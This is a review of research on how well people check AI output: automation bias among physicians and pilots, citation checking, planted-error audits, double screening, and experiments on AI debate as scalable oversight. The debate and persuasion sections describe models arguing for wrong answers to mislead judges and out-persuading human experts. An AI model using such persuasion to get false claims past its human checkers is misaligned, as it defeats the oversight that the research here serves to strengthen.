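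The aid still improved the students' overall performance, because it helped with the other 88 of the 100 events. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They also underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They relied on it anyway, which suggests that telling people a machine makes mistakes may not be enough to make them check it.

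Omission errors may be even harder to avoid when reading an AI-written report than in the simulator, where the missing information was on the same screen.

### Physicians reviewing AI drafts and advice

Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine. In 2025 Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians (65% to 75%) did not adequately address the errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

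The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. The miss rate was higher, so some of them apparently edited a draft but left the error in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that a person checked the facts in a text.

A trial from mid-2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured how wrong advice affects diagnosis. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, accuracy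 on those cases was about 29 percentage points lower. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but because the researchers planted the errors, the result depends more on the physicians than on the model.

Review seems to work better when people know independently what the text should contain. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A person can compare such a note with a recording or their own memory of the appointment. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. The paper also warns that omissions are especially hard to find.

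In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the false statement, and the least experienced left it in. This result is encouraging, but it concerns a single error.

### What the checker has to compare the text with

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested how different kinds of evidence affect checking. The researchers gave 162 members of the public tables of facts that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, and asked them to mark each entry as correct or incorrect. The researchers had replaced some correct entries with plausible errors, so about 30% were wrong.

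One group could read the full article, another saw the three passages that search software ranked as most relevant to the answer, and a third saw an explanation from a language model.

| What people saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 74% | 91% |
| Three passages | 33 | 81% | 84% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 40% | 98% |

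The last two columns are estimates from the average accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report. People who saw the AI explanation caught about half as many errors as those who saw the passages. Their overall accuracy was 81%, not significantly below the other groups' 83% and 86%, because they accepted nearly all of the AI's answers, most of which were right. They were also just as confident as the other groups. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy or confidence would not have noticed that they caught fewer errors.

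The explanations were an unfair test of machine help in one respect, because the researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer but told participants that a different AI would check it. A model instructed to find faults might have helped more. The passages sometimes lacked the context needed to judge a list or summary that drew on several parts of the article. People with the full article judged those answers most accurately, but their lead over people given passages could have been due to chance.

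Most research reports would take longer to check than 33 seconds per claim, because that figure comes from short articles for general readers, with the source one click away. Even at that rate, checking 60 claims would take 33 minutes. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people investigated claims in data-driven articles with a set of checking tools. They reached an average of six verdicts in 24 minutes, or about four minutes per verdict. At that pace, 60 claims would take four hours, and judging whether each cited study was sound would take longer.

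### How much expertise helps

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that gives the clearest figures on expertise. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely to give a correct rating in those cases, but they were still wrong more than half the time.

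*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people are more likely to defer to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify, and that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often. How easily the output can be checked may matter as much as expertise. A radiologist can't look up the correct answer the way someone checking a citation can open the paper.

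The lay readers in the CSIRO experiment by Irons and colleagues caught a larger share of errors than the physicians who answered patients' messages. The two sets of errors were too different for a direct comparison. It also matters for oversight that the lay readers only had to look for errors, while the physicians were trying to get through their messages.

### How often people check without being told to

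People say they check AI output more often than experiments would suggest. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States. Many said they checked AI output, for example by comparing it with other online sources.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recorded behaviour instead. In March 2024, they invited 303 people to ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Some participants saw answers with no citations, and others saw answers with one or five. Some of those who saw citations were given unrelated links taken from other people's questions.

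Citations increased trust even when they were random, although relevant ones increased it more. Five citations increased trust no more than one did. Participants moved the mouse over a link to see its address for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%. This overstates how often they verified claims, because they could see the address without reading the page.

When people looked at random links, they gave the answer an average trust rating of 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. They may have noticed that the links were irrelevant and lowered their rating. But people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to look at its links, so the study does not show that looking reduced trust. Even the relevant links were search results that the researchers found after ChatGPT had written its answer, and nobody had confirmed that they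 supported the answer.

In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built CoSLR, a research assistant that requires users to approve the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report. Sixty-three people, mainly software engineering students and researchers, tried it for about 15 minutes each, then rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". On a scale of 1 to 5, 22 people chose 4 or 5, 22 chose 3, and 19 chose 1 or 2.

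These ratings measure stated attitudes rather than behaviour. The researchers did not plant errors or record whether participants opened the sources, and no participant completed a full review. Attitudes may not match how people check, since someone who claims to trust a summary may still check it before publishing it under their own name, and a self-described sceptic may approve everything without reading it.

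The design of the checkpoints is more concerning than the ratings because a user could pass each one with a single confirmation, so a record of approval would not be evidence that they had checked anything. Islam and colleagues suggest requiring people to open a cited source or compare specific claims with the evidence at the stages where an error would do the most damage.

### Why an explanation may not help

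Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that an explanation helps people make better decisions with AI only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI system recommends a route through a maze. If it draws the route, a person can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze. If it instead writes a paragraph about why it chose the left-hand exit, the person still has to solve the maze to know whether the answer is right.

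Highlighting the relevant passage in a source makes a claim easier to check, just as drawing the path through a maze makes its solution easier to check. A paragraph assuring the reader that the source supports the claim gives them more text to check.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed related experiments and found a similar pattern. People relied less on wrong answers when they could see sources or obvious inconsistencies, while explanations alone could make them rely more on both right and wrong answers. Easier checking is a plausible explanation for this pattern, but the evidence is mostly indirect because nearly all the studies measured whether people followed the AI, and few measured whether they had checked it.

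The results on random citations fit this argument. Citations make checking easier, but they don't help a reader who treats their presence as proof and never opens them.

### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In a 2021 experiment on nutrition decisions, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other ways of forcing people to think. According to Islam and colleagues' summary, these methods reduced over-reliance, but people rated them as less useful than quicker, easier designs.

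The method also takes some of the time that the AI system was supposed to save. Before opening an AI-written literature review, a checker could realistically spend ten minutes listing the studies and conclusions they expect, rather than write a full review of their own. Comparing the list with the AI's report could also expose omissions, at least of studies the checker already knows about.

Training has had mixed results. The physicians in Pakistan still followed bad advice after 20 hours of training. In another flight simulation, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone.

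The evidence for general warnings is even weaker. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study, people detected more errors when they were told where the system tended to fail. Such specific descriptions are more useful, but writing them requires testing the system, and testing it again when the supplier changes the model.

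A warning can also be specific to each answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on combined scores from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. However, the models may all miss the same error, and a green light on a wrong answer could discourage a physician from checking it.

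Planting errors can keep checkers alert in everyday work, as well as test them before a purchase. Airport security similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Most of the experiments above used far more errors than a checker would meet in a good report, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Planted errors would make mistakes less rare and give checkers prompt feedback.

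Planted errors also take time to find, and someone must remove them before publication. Suppose a checker reviews 20 reports a month and one report in five contains a planted error. After a year, the checker has faced 48 planted errors. If the checker caught 36 of them, or 75%, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 61% to 85%. An employer could therefore estimate a whole team's detection rate much sooner than one person's, but either estimate would apply only to errors that resemble the planted ones.

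### When people and AI do better together

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone compared people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The combination tended to do better than both when people alone were better than the AI, but it tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

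The experiments mostly used AI systems from before 2024, but later medical trials show a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, in which those with access to a language model had a median score of 76% and those without it had 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In a study of the general public that Blanchard and colleagues cite, people with a language model identified medical conditions less often than the model did alone, and no more often than people using their ordinary resources.

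The experiment with the animal articles is a partial exception. Readers would have been right 70% of the time by accepting every answer, and with the full article they were right 86% of the time. The article helped them, but so did the high error rate.

Those readers caught about 74% of wrong answers and mistakenly rejected about 9% of correct ones. Out of 100 answers with 30 errors, they would catch about 22 errors and reject about 6 correct answers, raising accuracy from 70% to 86%. With only 5 errors, they would catch about 4 and reject about 9 correct answers, lowering accuracy from 95% to 90%. At these rates, review improves accuracy only if more than about 11% of the answers are wrong.

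In this calculation, every rejection is final. But someone checking a report can look at a rejected claim again and restore it if the source supports it, so a mistaken rejection may waste only a few minutes. A person who changes a forecast has no such source, so mistaken changes are harder to catch.

### Named checkers, institutional duties and a test in the field

Lay readers with access to the source caught most planted errors in under a minute each, and human review removed most of the serious errors from speech-recognition notes. These results give some support to the view that a named person should check each output.

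The evidence that accountability itself makes people more careful is weaker. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly simulated flights, and telling some of them that they would be accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who felt personally accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that had not been there, so a checker could sincerely but wrongly say they had verified a claim.

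Other results are a reason to place duties on institutions and suppliers. People who saw passages caught about twice as many errors as people who saw AI explanations, and checkers rarely choose what the software displays. The results from physicians also support Green's objection that people can't reliably do the checks that policies expect of them.

Evidence from real workplaces is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes by specialists who had received AI-assisted reports about their patients with notes by specialists who had not. A classifier could not reliably tell the two sets apart, so there was no sign that specialists were copying the AI's conclusions. The comparison doesn't show whether they would have noticed an error.

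An organisation that produces several hundred AI-written reports a year could run a more direct test. It would randomly choose which reports need a named person's signature rather than just a team's approval, and which checkers get extra time and the exact supporting passages rather than the usual time and links. Each report would contain one planted error, either an unsupported claim or a missing study, which the organisation would correct before publication. Software would log which sources the checkers opened, and independent reviewers would look for real errors in a sample of approved reports.

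An organisation would need about 150 planted errors in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the share caught from 60% to 75%. It could use the same 300 reports to test both signatures and working conditions, but would need more if a few people did most of the checking.

If signatures increased the share of errors caught under ordinary conditions, that would be good evidence for requiring a named checker. If only time and passages helped, the duty should fall mainly on employers and suppliers. If signatures helped only when checkers also had the time and passages, a rule requiring one without the other would achieve little. If checkers missed most of the absent studies under every condition, the organisation would need another way to find omissions, such as assigning someone to search for evidence against the report.

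## Whether structured challenge finds more errors than reading

A second person who judges the same material independently catches most of what one reader misses. Other forms of structured challenge have a weaker record. Analysis of competing hypotheses did not make intelligence analysts measurably more accurate in a randomised test. Debate between AI models helps judges who cannot see the source, but it has not worked better than reading the source.

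### A second reader

*Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial on an online platform run by Cochrane. In the trial, 280 people made 24,942 decisions about 2,000 abstracts from two published reviews. Single screeners missed 13.4% of the relevant studies, and pairs missed 2.5%. Pairs would have missed 1.8% if the two screeners' mistakes had been independent, so different people mostly missed different studies.

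The benefit of a second screener depends on how experienced the first one is. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues, 2019) combined four evaluations in which nine reviewers did 23 screenings alone. Experienced reviewers missed a median of 3% of relevant studies, and less experienced reviewers missed a median of 13%. One of the less experienced reviewers missed 11 of the 19 relevant studies in a single review.

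Two of the evaluations also recalculated the reviews' results without the missed studies. The findings changed substantially in three of seven screenings, all by that reviewer. The experienced reviewers' omissions made little or no difference. With so few reviewers, the cause could be one person's carelessness rather than inexperience in general. Waffenschmidt and colleagues also suspect that vague criteria contributed, since the review with the narrowest question gave the best results.

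### Competing hypotheses

In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested the method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half of the analysts, chosen at random, had half a day of training and then used the method. The others worked however they liked. All had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe.

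Combining these probabilities gives the Conda tribe a 46% chance, the highest of the four. Of the analysts using the method, 36% chose the Conda, compared with 33% of those not using it. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Because the groups were so small, the method's true effect on the share of correct answers could plausibly be anywhere from a 24-percentage-point decrease to a 29-point increase.

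In their written work, analysts who used the method were more likely to consider all 12 characteristics (92%, compared with 68% of the others) and to test whether their conclusion depended on an assumption (60%, compared with 4%). But only 12% of them took the tribes' sizes into account, compared with 52% of the others. The method has no step for doing so. The characteristics alone made the man slightly more likely to be an Acanda than a Conda, but only 5% of the population were Acanda, so the true chance that he was one was 8%.

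Counting only the evidence against each explanation can also mislead. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example with five pieces of evidence. One explanation strongly fits four of them and strongly conflicts with the fifth. Another fits one and mildly conflicts with one, and the other three have no bearing on it. The second explanation ranks higher under the method because the evidence against it is weaker. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed this rule. Most weighed the evidence for and against, as the untrained analysts did.

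The trial could not test whether the method prompts people to think of other explanations, which may be its main benefit to someone checking an AI-written report. The task supplied all four explanations, and every untrained analyst identified them.

Simple arithmetic on the same analysts' answers did much better. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each person's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%. An organisation can do this with any group whose members give probabilities separately, although it has to pay for several people's estimates.

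### Assigned critics and sincere ones

A devil's advocate may be less useful than someone who really disagrees. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissenters with devil's advocates whose real opinion matched the assigned position, contradicted it, or was unknown. People who faced sincere dissent came up with more and better solutions than people who faced any of the three kinds of devil's advocate. In an earlier experiment, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view.

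These experiments counted ideas, not errors found, and they do not show that a devil's advocate is worse than no challenge. They do suggest that a health authority with doubts about a report on home visits should send it to a researcher whose own trial found no effect, rather than assign a colleague to object. An AI model instructed to argue against the report is more like the assigned colleague than the researcher, although people may respond differently to a machine playing a role.

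### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The best-known debate experiments use questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters have the story, while the judge sees only their arguments and short quotations that software has verified. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. They assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

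The table gives the share of questions that judges answered correctly. The 2023 results come from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, which recorded 413 debates and consultancies. The 2024 results come from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan, Hughes and colleagues.

| Experiment | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, human debaters, human judges | not tested | 74% | 84% |
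| 2023, GPT-4 debaters, human judges | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| 2024, GPT-4 Turbo debaters, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| 2024, GPT-4 Turbo debaters, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, which explains part of the 2023 result. When it argued for the wrong answer, judges were wrong 13% of the time, compared with 40% when a human adviser did. GPT-4 also quoted less evidence than people did and often repeated the same quotations.

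The judges' 88% accuracy is impressive because people who can read the story get about 89% of such questions right. The stories were typically around 5,000 words, while the debates had a limit of 900. However, Khan and colleagues had selected the best 21 of 30 judges, based on the judges' agreement with each other and the quality of their explanations.

Much of debate's advantage comes from hiding the source article from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on 128 questions from each of nine datasets. When only the debaters had the article, judges did better with debate than when they answered alone without the article, but worse than when they read it themselves. When judges and debaters had the same information, as in mathematics and logic questions, weaker judges did little or no better with debate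 than when they answered alone.

These models are old, but the distinction is still useful. A checker who doubts one citation should open the paper. If the evidence fills 140 web pages, a debate that identifies the few disputed passages could save most of a day.

Debate's lead over a single adviser may also be smaller in practice than in the table. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that forcing an adviser to defend answers it would not endorse can make consultancy artificially weak. Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the model choose which answer to defend. With a single adviser, the judge was equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right or the wrong answer. In a debate, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

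Whether debate improves a checker's accuracy depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose debate raises the share of wrong answers that the checker rejects from 20% to 50%, but lowers the share of right answers accepted from 95% to 90%. Overall accuracy improves only if the system is wrong more than one time in seven. If the system is right 95% of the time, debate would lower the checker's accuracy unless the checker looked again at rejected answers.

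### Contested claims and judges with opinions

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes a trial on a subject people often have strong views about. Participants with differing beliefs judged difficult claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against scientific papers. Reading a debate between AI models raised participants' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

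*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported that debate produced a larger gain, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and that a single adviser again produced none. Weaker AI models acting as judges did not benefit from debate, so an organisation could lose the gain by replacing its human judges with a weaker model.

Two trials with similar results are better evidence for debate than the story experiments alone. After the debates, judges still got 30% of the answers wrong in the COVID-19 trial and 42% in the later one. The COVID-19 trial compared debate with help from an adviser, not with the same time spent reading scientific papers, so it does not show whether debate or reading would help a checker more.

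The way people run a debate matters too. In the 2023 experiment with human debaters, judges missed a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of the debates they got wrong. In 25% of them, judges stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Requiring a second round would be a simple improvement.

### A persuasive system and its judge

The main danger in using AI models as challengers is that a persuasive model could convince a checker of something false. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems were consistently more persuasive than human experts, including world championship debaters. This held even when the experts chose the issue, researched it beforehand and could win a £1,000 bonus. AI systems were also more than three times as effective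 as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI system that was limited to messages of human length, written at human speed. The AI's usual speed is a serious problem for a checker, who may need several minutes to verify a claim that a model produced in a second. However, the experiments measured how much people changed their minds, not whether they moved toward the truth.

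*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a single adviser. Khan and colleagues had a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive. With a single adviser, this made judges less accurate because it helped wrong answers more than right ones. In debates, it helped the honest side more, and judges became more accurate.

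The best evidence that an opponent protects the judge from being misled comes from an experiment in which both debaters were equally capable, software verified their quotations, and a word limit stopped either of them from overwhelming the judge with claims. The protection may depend on these conditions. Without a word limit or verified quotations, a strong model could beat a weaker one by making more claims. Organisations that use debate should keep all three conditions.

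### Critics that find false faults

A critic model working alone is also a single adviser, because it argues only that the report is wrong. Experiments by Saunders and colleagues and by Kirgis and colleagues showed that critics can help. But a critic asked to find faults may also invent some, and someone has to investigate every fault it reports.

In the earlier example of a report with 60 claims, 3 of them unsupported, a critic that flags 90% of the unsupported claims and 10% of the supported ones would raise about eight objections, nearly six of them false. Checking them all at six minutes each would take about 50 minutes.

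If the critic flagged half of the supported claims instead, the checker would need three hours to investigate 31 objections. Reading claims at random for three hours would uncover about 1.6 unsupported claims. The critic would still uncover more, but by a much smaller margin. False objections also make up a larger share of all objections as reports improve. If only one claim in 60 were unsupported, the first critic would raise more than six false objections for every real one.

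False objections waste time, and they can also persuade the checker to delete sound claims. A checker who accepted one in five of the first critic's false objections would delete about one sound claim from the report and fewer than three bad ones. Requiring each objection to quote the relevant passage would make false objections easier to dismiss. Letting the writer model reply would also give the checker the other side of the argument.

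### Why copies of one model make poor challengers

Challenge works best when the challenger makes different mistakes from the author. Two copies of the same model learned from the same text, so if many websites repeat a wrong figure, both copies may have learned it, and the challenger would then agree with the author's mistake.

Suppose each of three models is wrong on 20% of questions. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong together on 0.8% of questions. If half of each model's mistakes come from something they all learned, that figure rises to about 10%. In those cases, even long discussion among them is unlikely to reveal the error.

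Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested discussion among models on 202 forecasting questions from a Metaculus tournament. The three models in each group made separate forecasts, read each other's forecasts and reasoning, then revised their own. Some groups had one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and others had three copies of one model. Each group's forecast was the median of its models' forecasts. The score was log loss, which is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability given to what happened. Lower scores are better.

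| Group | Information | Before discussion | After discussion | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed models | Same for each model | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Mixed models | Different for each model | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model | Same for each copy | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model | Different for each copy | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Mixed groups improved by about 4%, but groups of copies did not. The gain is small, equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. It is also uncertain, because Schneider and Schramm made four comparisons without adjusting for the number of tests. A standard adjustment would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125, and none of the four results would meet it.

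The researchers had expected models to benefit from sharing facts, but giving models more information did not improve their separate forecasts, so there may have been little of value to share. They suggest as an explanation that copies have the same biases and so offer each other no outside perspective. That is plausible, but they did not measure how often the models made the same mistake.

Using writer and critic models from different companies reduces the errors they share but doesn't eliminate them, because companies train on much of the same public text. An organisation can measure the overlap by testing both models on claims that experts have already checked. If each model misjudges 20% of the claims, including 15% that both misjudge, the critic will miss three-quarters of the writer's errors. A less accurate critic could be more useful if it shares fewer of the writer's errors.

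### Where challenge repays its cost

Double screening adds a lot of work. In Gartlehner and colleagues' trial, pairs correctly excluded 68.7% of irrelevant studies, compared with 79.2% for single screeners, so pairs had more papers to read in full. For a search with 5,000 abstracts, 100 of them relevant, these rates imply that adding a second screener would catch about 11 more relevant studies but also send about 500 more irrelevant ones to full-text reading. At 30 seconds an abstract and five minutes a paper, that is about 85 extra hours, or nearly eight hours for each additional relevant study.

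According to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, single screening takes about 60% less time than double screening. A team writing a national treatment guideline should usually still screen twice, because one missed trial could change the recommendation, but a ministry that wants a background briefing by Friday probably shouldn't.

Teams can also reserve the second screener for borderline abstracts. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* found that one reviewer may be enough to exclude an abstract that fails several criteria or a single, clearly objective criterion. This approach kept 98% to 100% of the relevant studies.

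Structured challenge of an AI-written report is most likely to be worth the effort when it brings in evidence that the checker would not otherwise see. If the conclusion rests on one short paper, the checker should read it instead. If the report may have missed a study, someone should search for contrary evidence without first seeing the report's list of sources. Debate is worth trying when the sources are too long to read and the decision is important enough to justify hearing both sides.

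For forecasts, a round of discussion among three different models takes only a few extra model calls, so even a 4% improvement could be worthwhile for a decision involving millions of euros. A discussion among three copies of one model would take about as many calls, and there is no evidence that it would help.

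## Whether people improve AI forecasts by changing them

People have improved some forecasts by changing them and made others worse. Planners at three of four companies made sales forecasts more accurate on average, but nine in ten judges in an American city did worse than the risk score they overruled. In both cases, simple statistical tools produced the original forecasts. There is much less evidence about people who change a language model's forecasts.

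### What a change is worth

Suppose a system gives an event a 70% chance and an expert raises the forecast to 90%. The change worsens the expected Brier score by (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 if the true chance is 70%, and improves it by the same amount if the true chance is 90%. It improves the expected score only if the true chance is above 80%, halfway between the two forecasts.

Changing a forecast in the right direction can still make it worse if the change is too large. If the true chance of an event is 75% and an expert raises the AI's forecast from 70% to 90%, the forecast goes from 5 points too low to 15 points too high, which worsens its expected Brier score by 0.02.

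The value of letting people override a system depends on how often, and by how much, their changes move forecasts toward the truth. For example, an expert might raise some forecasts from 70% to 90%. If the true chance is 90% in half of those cases and 70% in the other half, the gains and losses cancel out and the expert's time is wasted. If it is 90% in six cases out of ten and 70% in the rest, the changes improve the Brier score by an average of 0.008.

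Experts can easily overlook the harm of an unjustified change. Raising a forecast from 70% to 90% improves its Brier score by 0.08 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.32 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, an expert who makes this change will look right about seven times out of ten. The three large losses outweigh the seven small gains, but the expert may notice only that most of the changes seemed to work.

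### Sales forecasts at four companies

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) is the largest field study of the changes people make to computer forecasts, covering more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies. At each company, a program forecast demand for each product from past sales. Staff then met and changed some of the forecasts because of promotions, price changes, the weather or other information. At three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it. Upward changes were also much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones.

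*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper on the same companies, reports that the three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The fourth company, a retailer, changed about 10%. The table shows the gap between forecast and actual sales, as a percentage of sales, for the forecasts that staff changed.

| Change | Median error before | Median error after | Mean error before | Mean error after |
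|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers lowered the forecast | 20.7% | 15.7% | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Manufacturers raised the forecast | 20.2% | 17.6% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Retailer lowered the forecast | 25.0% | 20.9% | 40.9% | 28.5% |
| Retailer raised the forecast | 21.2% | 43.2% | 32.1% | 64.9% |

When manufacturers raised forecasts, the median error fell but the mean error rose, because a few changes were badly wrong. At the retailer, about half of the increases were in the wrong direction and another third were too large. Fildes and colleagues attribute much of this to optimism. The retailer's staff also confused forecasting demand with deciding how much to stock. A shop may sensibly order more than it expects to sell, but if it adds the extra to the forecast, it can't tell how accurate the forecast was.

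Larger changes were more often in the right direction. Among the manufacturers' increases, 74% of the larger half were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half. This is probably because people make large changes when they have solid information, such as a confirmed promotion, and small ones when they have a hunch. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, a report for practitioners by Fildes and Goodwin, suggests considering whether halving the number of changes would make any difference to accuracy.

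Banning small changes is not enough. Fildes and colleagues tested the effect of cancelling the smaller half of all changes. This barely improved the forecasts that people had raised, because most of the lost accuracy came from large mistakes. It made the forecasts that people had lowered less accurate, because even the small decreases were usually in the right direction.

The programs these planners corrected were easier to improve on than the systems today's forecasters work with. They used outdated methods, and at the retailer, repeating the last period's sales gave a more accurate forecast than the program did. The programs also had no information about promotions. A language model could read the promotion calendar, which would remove much of the planners' advantage. But it might not be better at calculating a forecast from past sales, since Xu and colleagues conclude that current evidence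 does not show that language models extend a series of numbers better than specialised models do.

Newer retail studies also give mixed results. In a large field experiment by Revilla and colleagues, automated forecasts did best when demand was uncertain and the forecast was short-term, while people improved forecasts in more stable conditions and over longer periods (summarised in Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026, *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*). People may help less when demand is uncertain because there is more random variation and they see patterns in it. Laboratory experiments have also found this habit.

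In a bakery study by Fahse and colleagues, AI support made next-day sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell. A bakery that runs out of bread loses customers, so the most accurate sales forecast isn't necessarily the best number of loaves to bake. The baker can allow for that when deciding how many to bake, without changing the forecast.

### Judges who overruled a risk score

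*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, then recommended release or detention. The 62 judges in the study decided 37,855 cases. They overruled 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

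Judging these overrides is difficult because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues took advantage of cases reaching judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone with a risk score below a certain level, so their cases gave a good estimate of how that whole group would behave. The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, which separates a judge's skill at predicting risk from the judge's willingness to accept it. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores.

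The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better judges had about as much experience as the others, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they placed more importance on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm did not consider, while the weaker judges placed more importance on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

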